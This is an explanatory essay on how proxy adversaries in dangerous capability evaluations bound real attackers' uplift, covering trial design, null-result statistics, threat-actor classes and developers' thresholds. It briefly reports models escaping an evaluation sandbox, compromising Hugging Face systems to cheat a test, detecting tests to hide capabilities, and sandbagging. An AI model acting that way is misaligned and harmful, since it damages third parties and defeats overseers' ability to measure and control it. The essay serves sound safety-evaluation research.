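# How representative must a proxy adversary be in dangerous capability evaluations?

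## What is a proxy adversary, and why do evaluations need one?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's computers. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and some governments run their own. In the tests, a volunteer, a contractor, a member of staff or another AI model stands in for the threat actor, meaning the real person, group or state whose attack the testers fear. This stand-in is called the proxy adversary, or proxy for short.

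Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new chatbot would help a terrorist with no scientific training grow a dangerous virus. The developer recruits volunteers with little laboratory experience and gives half of them the chatbot and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Both groups work on a harmless organism that requires similar techniques, and after some weeks the developer counts how many people in each group finished. Researchers have run trials of roughly this kind. In one trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on how many people completed a multistage task, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The developer would still have to work out what such a result implies about the terrorist.

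The gap between the two groups is the model's uplift, meaning an attacker's success with the model minus success with the other tools available. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government institutes that test AI, likewise describes human uplift studies as a comparison with a "status quo" such as the internet. This comparison is needed because a model that recites a textbook adds little for someone who already owns it. CSIS similarly defines a dangerous capability as a skill that "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", so a model can do very well on a biology exam without having one.

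Many evaluations use no volunteers. Developers put fixed sets of questions to a model, or ask specialists to grade its answers. Google, for example, had experts judge whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Red teams, groups of testers who play the attacker, try to get forbidden material out of a model and often stop once they have it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that none of this shows what a person could do with the material. These tests still include a proxy adversary, though a less visible one. Whoever wrote the questions decided what an attacker would ask, and the red team decided how hard an attacker would try.

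### Why nobody tests the real thing

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1, is a draft of voluntary guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It lists the difficulty of emulating threat actors as the fourth of seven challenges in managing misuse. According to the draft, testers may be unable to simulate an attacker's resources, time, infrastructure or niche expertise. A realistic imitation may also be "prohibitively dangerous or unethical", for example if it involves attempting to develop a volatile substance, generating intimate images of people without their consent, or harming real people. A larger budget can help with the first problem by paying for better proxies and more of their time, but it would not make it acceptable to let a novice grow smallpox to find out whether a novice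 can.

Even a contained test can do damage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS says that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories, military systems or real crises, and that after containment failures like this one, they should not. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that arise while developers train and evaluate highly capable AI agents.

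Other tests would be illegal. A researcher who breaks into a working hospital's network without permission generally commits a crime, whatever the purpose. A developer can remove some obstacles itself, for instance by waiving its terms of service for a red team, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests, but it cannot consent on the hospital's behalf.

Secrecy also makes it harder to judge how well a proxy represents real attackers. Governments and specialists closely guard information about chemical and biological weapons, so a developer may have nobody on hand who knows what a workable attack looks like. Vaccaro and colleagues list "hidden ground truth", meaning that testers may not know the correct answers, among the special difficulties of studying malicious tasks, along with the ethical bar on "live-fire" trials. Attackers hide their methods too, so evaluators have little to compare a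 proxy with. Cyberattacks are a partial exception. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that AI companies' security analyses have found malicious actors and state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations. These findings give evaluators some real attacks to compare with their tests.

The guidelines are still in draft. NIST released a first version in July 2024 and revised it after comments from more than 70 experts. Its list of current drafts, updated on March 2, 2026, still shows the January 2025 version as the latest. NIST has since begun separate guidance on uplift. On November 24, 2026, its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence asked for public comment on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence.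 The comment period runs until February 22, 2027.

### Four substitutions

The laboratory trial differs from the attack most obviously in using volunteers, but it also replaces the model, the task and the setting. Each of these replacements can make the danger look smaller or larger than it is.

A volunteer standing in for an attacker may differ from that attacker in motivation and skill. A volunteer who works limited hours and loses nothing by failing may give up on a problem that a committed attacker would work on for a year, in which case the trial understates the danger. But if the volunteer is a biology student with steady hands and a habit of following protocols, and the attacker has neither, the trial overstates what the attacker could do. CSIS describes expertise, money, materials and access as rungs of a ladder, some of which each actor already has before using the model. The same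 model can supply the one rung a trained expert is missing and still leave a novice far from the top. A proxy who is too skilled may therefore raise the success rate but lower the uplift, because a skilled person needs the model less.

The model tested can also be a proxy, meaning that its results serve as evidence about a different model. The trial with 153 participants used models from mid-2025, so anyone who cites it in a decision about a model from late 2026 is treating the older models as proxies. The newer model is probably more capable, so the old result probably understates the danger. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends proxy models for forecasting before a developer has trained a new model, and asks the developer to state how uncertain the comparison is. Even a test of the model that the public will get can understate the danger, because an attacker may do more elicitation than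 the evaluators did. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its best, through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. The difference between what the attacker and the evaluators get out of the same model is called the elicitation gap. A test can also overstate the danger if evaluators use a version without safeguards, since the released version will refuse some of the requests that the test version answered.

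A proxy task is a safe or simpler task that evaluators test in place of the harmful one, such as growing the harmless organism in the developer's trial. A written test can also stand in for laboratory work. In one study that CSIS reports, nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The bench trial found no significant effect. The two studies differed in more than the task, so the task alone may not explain the different results, but the contrast shows how badly a written test might mislead someone who treated it as a measure of laboratory work. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns more generally that cheap early benchmarks may suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm. A proxy task can also understate the danger. If the harmless organism is harder to grow than the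 dangerous one, volunteers will fail at something the attacker never has to do.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a check on proxy tasks. Researchers would score tasks on a common set of dimensions, calculate how similar any two are, and test whether performance on one safe task predicts performance on similar safe tasks. They would extend the prediction to the harmful task they cannot run only if that test succeeds. The suggested threshold is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, meaning the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in performance on tasks not used to fit the prediction. That is a low threshold for a decision about biological weapons, and going from safe tasks to a harmful one is still an extrapolation.

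The volunteers work in a laboratory that somebody else has equipped, while a terrorist has to obtain the materials without alarming the supplier, find a place to work and avoid the police. The trial therefore makes these parts of the work easier than they would be for a terrorist. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that harm often comes at the end of a chain of tasks, only some of which a model makes easier, and that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk more than the model does. A state with an advanced laboratory, however, would have better facilities than the trial provides. The test setting can also affect the model itself. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

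A single trial can underestimate the risk because the participant is less capable than a real attacker, and also overestimate it because the setting is easier than it would be in practice. These errors may not cancel out, and nobody can measure the remaining error because nobody can run the real attack.

### Three claims that a test can support

How much these errors matter depends on whether the developer wants to claim that the danger exists, that it does not exist, or that the uplift has a particular size. The same trial can be good evidence for one of these claims and poor evidence for another.

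The easiest claim to support is that the danger exists. A trial supports it if untrained volunteers complete the task with the model and hardly any do so without it. If the task and setting were also no easier than the real ones, the model can help a novice get that far. Low motivation among the volunteers does not weaken this conclusion, because a more motivated attacker with the same skills would presumably do at least as well. The trial still needs a comparison group without the model, because otherwise it might only show that the task was easy.

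Showing that the danger does not exist is much harder, because a proxy can fail for many reasons. The volunteers may have lost interest, the evaluators may have prompted the model badly, or the proxy task may have been too difficult. A failure is reassuring only if the proxy was at least as dangerous as the threat actor, which makes it a bounding adversary. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because testing "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies added these safeguards without having shown that the danger was real.

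A result of "no significant effect" in a small trial may be compatible with a large effect as well as with none. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want researchers to use equivalence testing, in which they state in advance how large an effect would matter for safety and then check whether the data exclude an effect of that size. They also ask for trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern, such as a fivefold improvement, because they consider overlooking a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. This is good advice, but it deals only with chance. A trial of ten thousand volunteers could exclude any worrying effect among people like them without showing whether terrorists are similar to those volunteers.

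To say how large the uplift is, evaluators need a trustworthy number from both groups. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the AI model alone, and people with the model. The middle condition reveals whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer. As their main measure they use a ratio,

U = (performance with the model) ÷ (performance without it),

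so that U = 1 means no uplift. A ratio and a difference can give quite different impressions. If success rises from 2% to 10%, the difference is 8 percentage points and U is 5. If it rises from 40% to 48%, the difference is again 8 points and U is only 1.2. Odds are a third scale: multiplying the odds by 4.7 would take a group from one success in ten to about one in three.

When nobody succeeds without the model, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. An infinite U calls for caution in small trials because a single success can produce it, as when none of 20 people succeeds without the model and one of 20 succeeds with it.

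The size of the uplift is also the claim most sensitive to a poor choice of proxy, because the proxy's skill affects the success rates both with and without the model. Suppose a model raises the success rate of complete novices from 0% to 2%, of people with some training from 20% to 60%, and of experts from 90% to 95%. An evaluator who recruited experts out of caution would get the highest success rate of the three groups, but would report an uplift of 5 percentage points when a moderately trained attacker would gain 40.

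## When does a proxy's result bound what a real attacker can do?

The developer in the virus example wants to know how likely the terrorist is to succeed with the chatbot's help. Its trial cannot measure that probability, but it may show that the probability is at least some value (a lower bound) or at most some value (an upper bound). To argue that the chatbot is safe to release without special safeguards, the developer needs an upper bound.

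### From the volunteers to the terrorist

Suppose 30% of the volunteers with the chatbot grow the harmless organism. The developer can treat 30% as a lower bound on the terrorist's chance of growing the dangerous virus if the virus is no harder to grow, the terrorist's workplace is no worse than the laboratory, and the terrorist has at least as much skill, time, money, access and information as the volunteers. The last condition often fails, for example when the volunteers are biology students and the terrorist has no laboratory experience.

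If no volunteer succeeds, the developer can conclude that the terrorist would fail too only if every comparison is reversed. The harmless organism must be no harder to grow than the virus, and the laboratory must be no worse than the terrorist's workplace. The volunteers must have at least as much skill, time, money, access and information as the terrorist, and they must get at least as much help from the chatbot. An advantage in one of these does not reliably make up for a shortfall in another. For example, ten virologists with two weeks might fail at a task that one mediocre microbiologist could finish in two years.

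The two bounds need opposite conditions, so only an exact copy of the attack would provide both, and in practice evaluators have to choose one. An easier task and plenty of help for the proxy make a failure more reassuring and a success less alarming. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's account of how it assesses severe risks, describes some of its evaluations this way. They can help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level, but a high score on them does not establish that it has.

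*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that, besides being easy, the proxy task must be one that a model has to be able to do in order to succeed at the dangerous task. Suppose testers ask a model to write code that exploits a flaw in a company's firewall, and the model fails. This puts no upper bound on break-ins if an attacker can have the same model write an email that persuades an employee to hand over a password. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify assuming that the proxy task is necessary when the concern is misuse by people, but the evaluators would have to understand the possible routes to harm as well as the attackers do.

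Evaluators can also raise a lower bound by seeking a model's best result instead of its average. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) favors small numbers of realistic tasks, in which people step in when an AI agent runs into a refusal, a CAPTCHA or a technical fault. That makes sense for misuse, because an attacker would also deal with a CAPTCHA by hand. The best result anyone has obtained is strictly a lower bound, since somebody else might do better, although the paper describes its goal as finding the "upper bound" of what agents can achieve.

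### A proxy at least as dangerous as the attacker

An evaluator who cannot find an exact match for the threat actor can look for a proxy that is clearly more dangerous. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, calls such a proxy a bounding adversary. The essay breaks an evaluation into four steps: the developer chooses a measure of harm, builds a proxy task, gets the model to perform as well as it can on that task, and extrapolates from the result to the original measure. The bounding adversary carries out the third step. It is usually a red team that replaces an untrusted human user. When the worry is that the tested model might hide its abilities, the adversary can instead be a substitute model that the developer builds to behave as badly as the real one plausibly could.

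Redwood Research proposes judging whether a red team is good enough by comparing its labor and skills with those of the attackers it represents. In its example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all the likely lone-wolf terrorists combined, and each is probably more skilled. If the contractors cannot get dangerous help out of the model, the terrorists presumably cannot either.

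This argument is persuasive for a test done entirely at a keyboard, but it has to account for time. A hundred contractors working 40 hours a week for four weeks put in 16,000 hours, about as much as eight attackers working full time for a year. The contractors still may not be able to do in four weeks what the attackers could do in a year, because some work cannot be divided among a hundred people, and a cell culture takes as long to grow for a large team as for one person. The argument also compares the skills of typical members of each group, whereas an upper bound has to hold for the most capable terrorist in the pool, so one attacker with the right doctorate could invalidate it.

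Developers try to give the red team an advantage over real attackers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testing at the model's highest settings, using a version that rarely refuses and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the tests should also include further training, because attackers could train the model further too. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the red team extra advantages to compensate for the much greater effort a bad actor might put in.

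*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked example of a structured argument that a system is safe, gives red teamers one such advantage by letting them pursue harmful requests in any order. Real novices would have to ask in the order their project required. The easier rule means the developer doesn't have to model a novice's project, but the result probably overstates the danger.

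The European Union's code of practice for AI developers sets a slightly weaker standard. It requires elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misuse actors, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). If evaluators only try to match the attacker and underestimate the attacker even a little, the test no longer gives an upper bound.

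This approach also becomes less reliable as attack methods improve. Redwood Research concedes that no red team is likely to outdo all the world's machine learning researchers combined. That matters little at the time of the test, because the contractors can read the same published research as the terrorists, but it matters much more later. If a developer releases a model's weights in 2026, an attacker in 2028 can use methods developed since then, which no red team could have tried in 2026.

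Redwood Research suggests that developers account for future improvements in elicitation by forecasting them and by repeating the tests as methods improve. Repeating the tests works only while the model stays on the developer's own servers, where the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw it. An upper bound on such a model therefore holds until the next important advance in elicitation. For a model with public weights, the developer has to rely on the forecast.

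### Why uplift behaves differently

The argument for a bounding adversary assumes that extra skill, time and money never lower anyone's chance of success. This assumption is reasonable for success rates, but uplift can shrink as skill grows. Testing novices as well as experts does not solve this problem, as the hypothetical figures below show.

| Group | Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift in percentage points | Ratio |
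|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1% | 3% | 2 | 3.0 |
| Trained amateurs | 20% | 45% | 25 | 2.25 |
| Experts | 85% | 90% | 5 | 1.06 |

The experts' 90% is a sound upper bound on the amateurs' success rate. But the experts gain only 5 points from the model, and the novices only 2. A cautious developer might test both groups and assume that everyone else falls between them. It would then report an uplift of 2 to 5 points and miss the amateurs' 25-point gain.

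Amateurs would still gain by far the most percentage points if a model helped everyone equally, in the sense of tripling each group's odds of success (successes divided by failures). Novices would rise from 1% to about 3%, amateurs from 20% to 43%, and experts from 85% to 94%. Novices start so low that tripling their odds adds few percentage points, and experts have little room left to improve.

Comparing ratios does not solve the problem. The novices have the highest ratio in the table, so their result happens to be an upper bound on the amateurs' ratio. But if the amateurs had started from 10% and still reached 45%, their ratio would be 4.5, which is higher than the novices' ratio.

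Expert proxies can still put a useful ceiling on uplift for tasks that nearly everyone fails, including experts with the model. A group's uplift in percentage points can't exceed its success rate with the model, so if experts with the model succeed only 3% of the time, no less capable group can gain more than 3 points. For tasks that experts can already do, the ceiling is too high to be useful. For the results in the table, it is 90 points.

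Everywhere else, the developer has to test each group whose attacks it fears. CSIS similarly describes these evaluations as tests of what a model can enable "a particular actor" to accomplish. OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons also distinguish between actors. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

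The definitions behind these thresholds determine who can serve as a proxy. OpenAI counts as a novice anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so volunteers with no scientific training (the table's first row) would be weaker than the people the threshold describes, who may be closer to the second row. OpenAI also measures uplift against the tools available in 2021. A comparison group that uses today's internet, with its AI-written answers, may do better than people could in 2021, in which case the trial would understate the uplift OpenAI's threshold refers to.

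The uplift for experts may not stay small either. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that sophisticated attackers may find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to spend effort on a model that does not significantly exceed human abilities. If a model offers them something new, or makes an attack much cheaper, they have reason to invest heavily in it. Experts, rather than amateurs, could then get the greatest uplift.

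### What a failure is worth

Even a proxy who resembles the attacker perfectly can fail by chance. Suppose 20 volunteers try the task with the model, independently of each other, and all of them fail. If each one's true chance of success is p, the probability that all 20 fail is (1 − p)^20. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

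Twenty failures in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The rule of three approximates this upper bound by dividing 3 by the number of attempts, which gives 15% here. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 failures in a row. For an attack that could kill thousands of people, a possible 14% success rate is hardly reassuring, especially if many attackers try.

The calculation also assumes that the 20 attempts are independent. Suppose the volunteers work in four teams of five, and the members of each team share equipment and mistakes so completely that they succeed or fail together. The trial then has only four independent attempts, and the upper bound rises to 53%. Similarly, a red team that sends a model 100 prompts, adapting each one to the last answer, has arguably made one attempt, since a different team might have started from a better idea and succeeded.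 Evaluators who count those prompts as 100 independent trials greatly overstate how much they have learned.

A confidence bound also leaves out how the volunteers would have done if the model really were dangerous. Let a be the proxies' success rate with a dangerous model and b their success rate with a harmless one. The probability that n independent proxies all fail is (1 − a)^n with the dangerous model and (1 − b)^n with the harmless one. By Bayes' rule, a run of n failures multiplies the odds that the model is harmless by the ratio of these two probabilities:

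evidence factor = [(1 − b) ÷ (1 − a)]^n

Suppose committed volunteers would succeed 20% of the time with a dangerous chatbot and 1% of the time with a harmless one. If all twenty attempts fail, the odds that the chatbot is harmless increase by a factor of about 71. A developer who started at even odds would now put the chance that it is dangerous at 1.4%.

Suppose instead that the volunteers are half-hearted and would succeed only 4% of the time even with a dangerous chatbot. The same 20 failures then multiply the odds that the chatbot is safe by less than 2, and the developer should still put the chance of danger at about 35%. The two trials would look identical in a summary that reported only "0 of 20".

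How much evidence a developer needs depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If it considers releasing a dangerous model 1,000 times as bad as delaying a harmless one, it should want odds of at least 1,000 to 1 that the model is harmless before releasing it. Starting from even odds, that takes 33 straight failures by the committed volunteers, or 225 by the half-hearted ones. The number needed grows quickly if a lower success rate would count as dangerous. Telling a 1% success rate from a 0.1% rate to the same standard would take 764 straight failures, about five times the total enrollment of the 153-person laboratory trial. The number of volunteers a trial can recruit therefore limits how far even an unbroken run of failures can change anyone's beliefs, and a developer can calculate that limit before recruiting anyone.

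These figures depend on a, which a developer cannot measure directly because it cannot observe how its volunteers would do with a model more dangerous than any it has. It can estimate a with a positive control, an extra group that gets help already known to be good enough. In the virus trial, this group could put its questions to an experienced virologist instead of the chatbot. If these volunteers also fail, the trial probably could not have detected a dangerous chatbot, and the other volunteers' failures are weak evidence that the chatbot is safe.

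Redwood Research describes a similar check for tests without volunteers. Researchers train a model to underperform, then see whether their elicitation methods recover the ability it was hiding. Redwood notes three weaknesses. A model that hides its abilities without being trained to might do so by a different mechanism, a capable model might also underperform on the check itself, and the check works only for abilities that researchers have already seen. The virologist is a similarly imperfect control, because a human tutor might notice a trembling hand that a chatbot would miss, or might be worse than a future chatbot at everything else.

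The formula also simplifies by comparing one dangerous success rate with one harmless rate, while real models' rates may fall anywhere between or beyond them. Both kinds of calculation apply to people like the volunteers. Applying the result to the terrorist still requires the comparisons of ability, task and setting, for which there is no formula.

### Do evaluations give only lower bounds?

Many researchers would say that evaluators cannot hope to find an upper bound. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls it "a commonplace" that tests give only a lower bound on capability. Barnett and Thiergart, who make the case in most detail, argue that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best possible performance out of a model. More training, a better scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model could turn a failure into a success. In the cybersecurity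 test they use as an example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one type, then 71% after other researchers built it a better scaffold.

Barnett and Thiergart write that a model may learn a missing skill from material that a user gives it. Testers who find that a model lacks one skill needed for an attack therefore cannot be sure that it will still lack that skill when people use it. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failed evaluation is not, on its own, strong evidence that a capability is absent.

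*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) also treats the results of developers' own tests as lower bounds, because outsiders may have better tools, more computing power or different ideas about what a model is good at. It asks developers to publish their results as lower bounds and to state how they elicited them. Without the elicitation details, a statement about a model's capabilities is "really just a claim about a testing configuration", as *Frontier Lag* (2026) puts it.

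The objection is right about what a model could do when used as skillfully as possible. But misuse is a narrower problem, as Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge, because the developer only has to bound what particular people can get out of the model. They think evaluations could in principle assess misuse risk if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. In their view, evaluators can probably outperform amateurs who lack resources and expertise, but they are much more doubtful about states, whose abilities are classified and therefore hard to compare with anyone's.

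They also consider it extremely likely that evaluations as of 2024 would miss important routes to harm or fail to draw out a model's full capabilities. They and Redwood Research both accept that a stronger proxy's result can bound what a weaker attacker can do. They differ mainly on how often evaluators can show that their proxy is stronger than the attacker.

The arithmetic of null results supports a middle position. Twenty failures by committed volunteers shifted the odds by a factor of 71, which is strong evidence by most standards. A single volunteer's success would shift them the other way by a factor of only 20, the ratio of 20% to 1%. So failures don't always carry less information than successes. But the factor of 71 assumes that the volunteers would have succeeded 20% of the time with a dangerous model, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators can justify assumptions of this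 kind. A positive control can make the assumption more credible for tasks that people already know how to do, but it helps much less with an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

Evaluators also don't have to find the full extent of a model's ability. Redwood Research accepts incomplete elicitation if the developer keeps a safety margin between the measured result and the level it considers dangerous. If the red team fails at a task much easier than the real attack, a somewhat more skillful attacker might manage that task and still be far from causing harm. A stronger proxy and a margin can together give a usable upper bound even when neither would be enough alone. Deciding how large the margin should be is a separate problem, and a margin based on guesswork may be too small.

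The evaluators' lead over attackers also depends on security. Evaluators can gain this lead by testing a version of the model without safeguards and training it further for the dangerous task, while the public gets only monitored access to the ordinary version. If an attacker steals the weights, or the developer publishes them, the attacker can also remove the safeguards and train the model further. Barnett and Thiergart therefore consider preventing theft critical to any safety argument that relies on such advantages. They noted in 2024 that experts thought determined states could already steal the weights of leading models. An upper bound on what a terrorist can do with a chatbot may thus depend partly on how well the developer protects its servers, which laboratory trials don't measure.

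The case for treating a proxy's result as an upper bound looks good for amateurs who use a closely guarded model, at least until elicitation methods improve. It looks weak for states and for models with public weights. A developer without an upper bound can still decide what to do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* describes restricting access to a model as a rational hedge for a developer that cannot tell what others will be able to do with it.

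Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tries to reproduce the best elicitation it expects from attackers, but treats any one-time result as a lower bound because methods keep improving. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced such a decision about Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company had concluded from preliminary tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the level at which a model could, for example, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Although OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do this, it tightened security, paused internal work with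 Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, and began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

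## Which real attackers must the proxy represent?

A developer can make a much better case for an upper bound on what amateurs can do than on what states can do, so it has to decide whose attacks it is testing for. No group of volunteers resembles both a lone extremist with a chatbot and a defense ministry with its own laboratories.

### Novices, trained individuals, groups and states

Lone novices are potentially the largest group of attackers, because nearly everyone lacks the training to build a biological weapon. Very few of them would want to build one, and those few would start with little money or equipment. Counting every hobbyist as a possible attacker would overstate the group's size. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) lists as a "myth" the idea that the growth of do-it-yourself biology could offer bioterrorists knowledge, tools and equipment.

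Trained individuals, such as a disaffected laboratory scientist or security engineer, are much rarer than novices, but they may already have access at work to equipment or networks that a novice would have to buy or break into. Organized groups can pool money and divide the work, but they have more people who might talk to the police. Attackers also differ in their motives. A criminal gang usually wants money, which gives it a reason to prefer ransom to mass killing.

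States are few, but they have the most skill and money and can work on their own territory without fear of a police raid. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), states have a long record of applying the latest science to biological weapons, and Japan used plague to cause an epidemic in China during the Second World War. The paper finds no evidence that a state program has directly tried to develop or use a biological weapon that could threaten humanity's survival. But it warns that deterrence could give states a reason to try, especially if the treaty banning biological weapons broke down.

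CSIS compares threat actors by the resources and expertise each still needs before a particular harm becomes feasible for them. A more difficult attack is not necessarily more destructive. The evaluator has to work out which resources and expertise an actor would still lack with the model's help.

A model can explain uranium enrichment to a novice, but the novice still lacks centrifuges, uranium and a factory. CSIS cites a 2025 paper by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who argue that AI may lower the knowledge barriers for states that already have scientists, industry or civilian nuclear facilities.

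CSIS describes a similar case in biology, in which researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 working viruses. The project needed expert researchers, specially trained models and extensive laboratory screening, so testing volunteers who lack these could not show how much such models might help a well-equipped laboratory.

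CSIS recommends tests that compare what novices, experts, organizations and states can do with and without a model. Such tests are sensible but expensive, and it is hard to see who could stand in for a state. The comparison also omits how many actors are in each class, which matters a great deal if one class has thousands of members and another has two.

### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

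Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson added numbers to the comparison in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), a paper on whether biohackers, disgruntled postdocs or bad governments pose the greatest biological risk. They treat an attack as a chain of N steps, all of which the attacker must complete. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the chance of completing the whole chain is

P = s^N

where s is the chance of completing one step. Sandberg and Nelson assume that s rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve: it is close to zero for weak actors, climbs steeply, and levels off near one. They also assume that power follows a power law, so that weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

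They find that if an attack occurred, the attacker would probably be powerful, even though there are many more weak actors. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. The table illustrates why with invented figures for three classes of actor. It gives the expected number of successful attacks if every actor tries once.

| Steps in the attack | 1,000 novices, 20% per step | 20 trained people, 50% per step | 1 state program, 95% per step |
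|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.003 | 0.08 | 0.66 |

Novices account for 87% of the expected successes when the attack has two steps, but the state accounts for 89% when it has eight. A developer worried about a short, simple attack should therefore recruit novices as proxies, and one worried about a long, difficult attack should look for much stronger ones.

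The table also shows what happens if an AI model completes a step for the attacker. Each novice's chance of success increases fivefold, each trained person's doubles, and the state's rises by about 5%. But the novices' total remains tiny if the attack still has seven steps left.

The steps in a real attack are not equally hard, and Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest step limits an actor most. If a novice can easily manage seven steps but has almost no chance at the eighth, a model that helps only with the first seven barely improves the novice's chance of success. Evaluators would learn more by testing the step that stops the actor they are worried about, which may differ between a novice and a state.

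The model omits some important differences by reducing skill, money and access to a single quantity, power. A rich group may lack skill, for example, and a skilled postdoc may lack money. My table also simplifies, by assuming that everyone tries, but a government that could complete all eight steps may not want to.

### Whom the developers name

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain, and then use, such weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

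The threshold for new weapons concerns a well-resourced team, such as Anthropic's example of a program with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading international universities. A model reaches this threshold if it lets such a team do without a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be a few hundred. A trial with undergraduates would provide little evidence about that team, and a full-scale imitation of it could cost as much as the program.

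Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, from March 2025, added a weapons threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). The weapons thresholds in version 3.4 don't mention states, although Anthropic says it chose the well-resourced team to be realistic for real-world threat actors.

OpenAI also distinguishes novices from experts in its "High" and "Critical" biological thresholds. It associates "High" with more frequent terrorism by non-state actors using known threats. A model can also reach "Critical" without a human attacker if it can complete the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat when connected to the necessary equipment. Testing for this capability has to be done on the model itself, without a human volunteer.

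OpenAI's cyber thresholds do not specify the attacker's skill. "High" depends on whether a model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, and "Critical" on what the model can do against well-defended systems. An evaluator can measure much of this by running the model alone, but still has to choose how much expert help to give it.

Version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, instead bases its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on the help a model gives to actors with low to medium resources. Taken literally, this threshold could cover a virologist with no money, who would not count as a novice under OpenAI's threshold. Volunteers who are suitable proxies for one company's threshold can therefore be poor proxies for another's.

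The thresholds may change again. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would develop its Preparedness Framework further to reflect future models and the environments they work in. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) still lists separate evaluations for "High" and "Critical" biological capabilities. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

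That rating affects which proxy is most useful. Once OpenAI treats a model as able to help novices, another successful trial with novices would not move it to a higher level, but one with experts might. A novice trial could still matter if OpenAI wanted evidence for relaxing its safeguards.

### Novices or experts first

People who favor testing novices first emphasize how many novices there are. Suppose one person in a million would attempt a mass killing with a biological weapon if it were feasible. A country of 300 million would have 300 such people. If the country had 200,000 biology PhDs, and they were just as likely as anyone else to make such an attempt, the expected number among them would be 0.2. An expert would then have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose the same risk.

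That ratio is large but not absurd for a difficult attack. If a novice's chance of success were one in 10,000, an expert would need only a 15% chance to reach it. The assumption that motive is independent of training is also doubtful. The FBI concluded that a senior government biodefense researcher, who died before he could be tried, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001.

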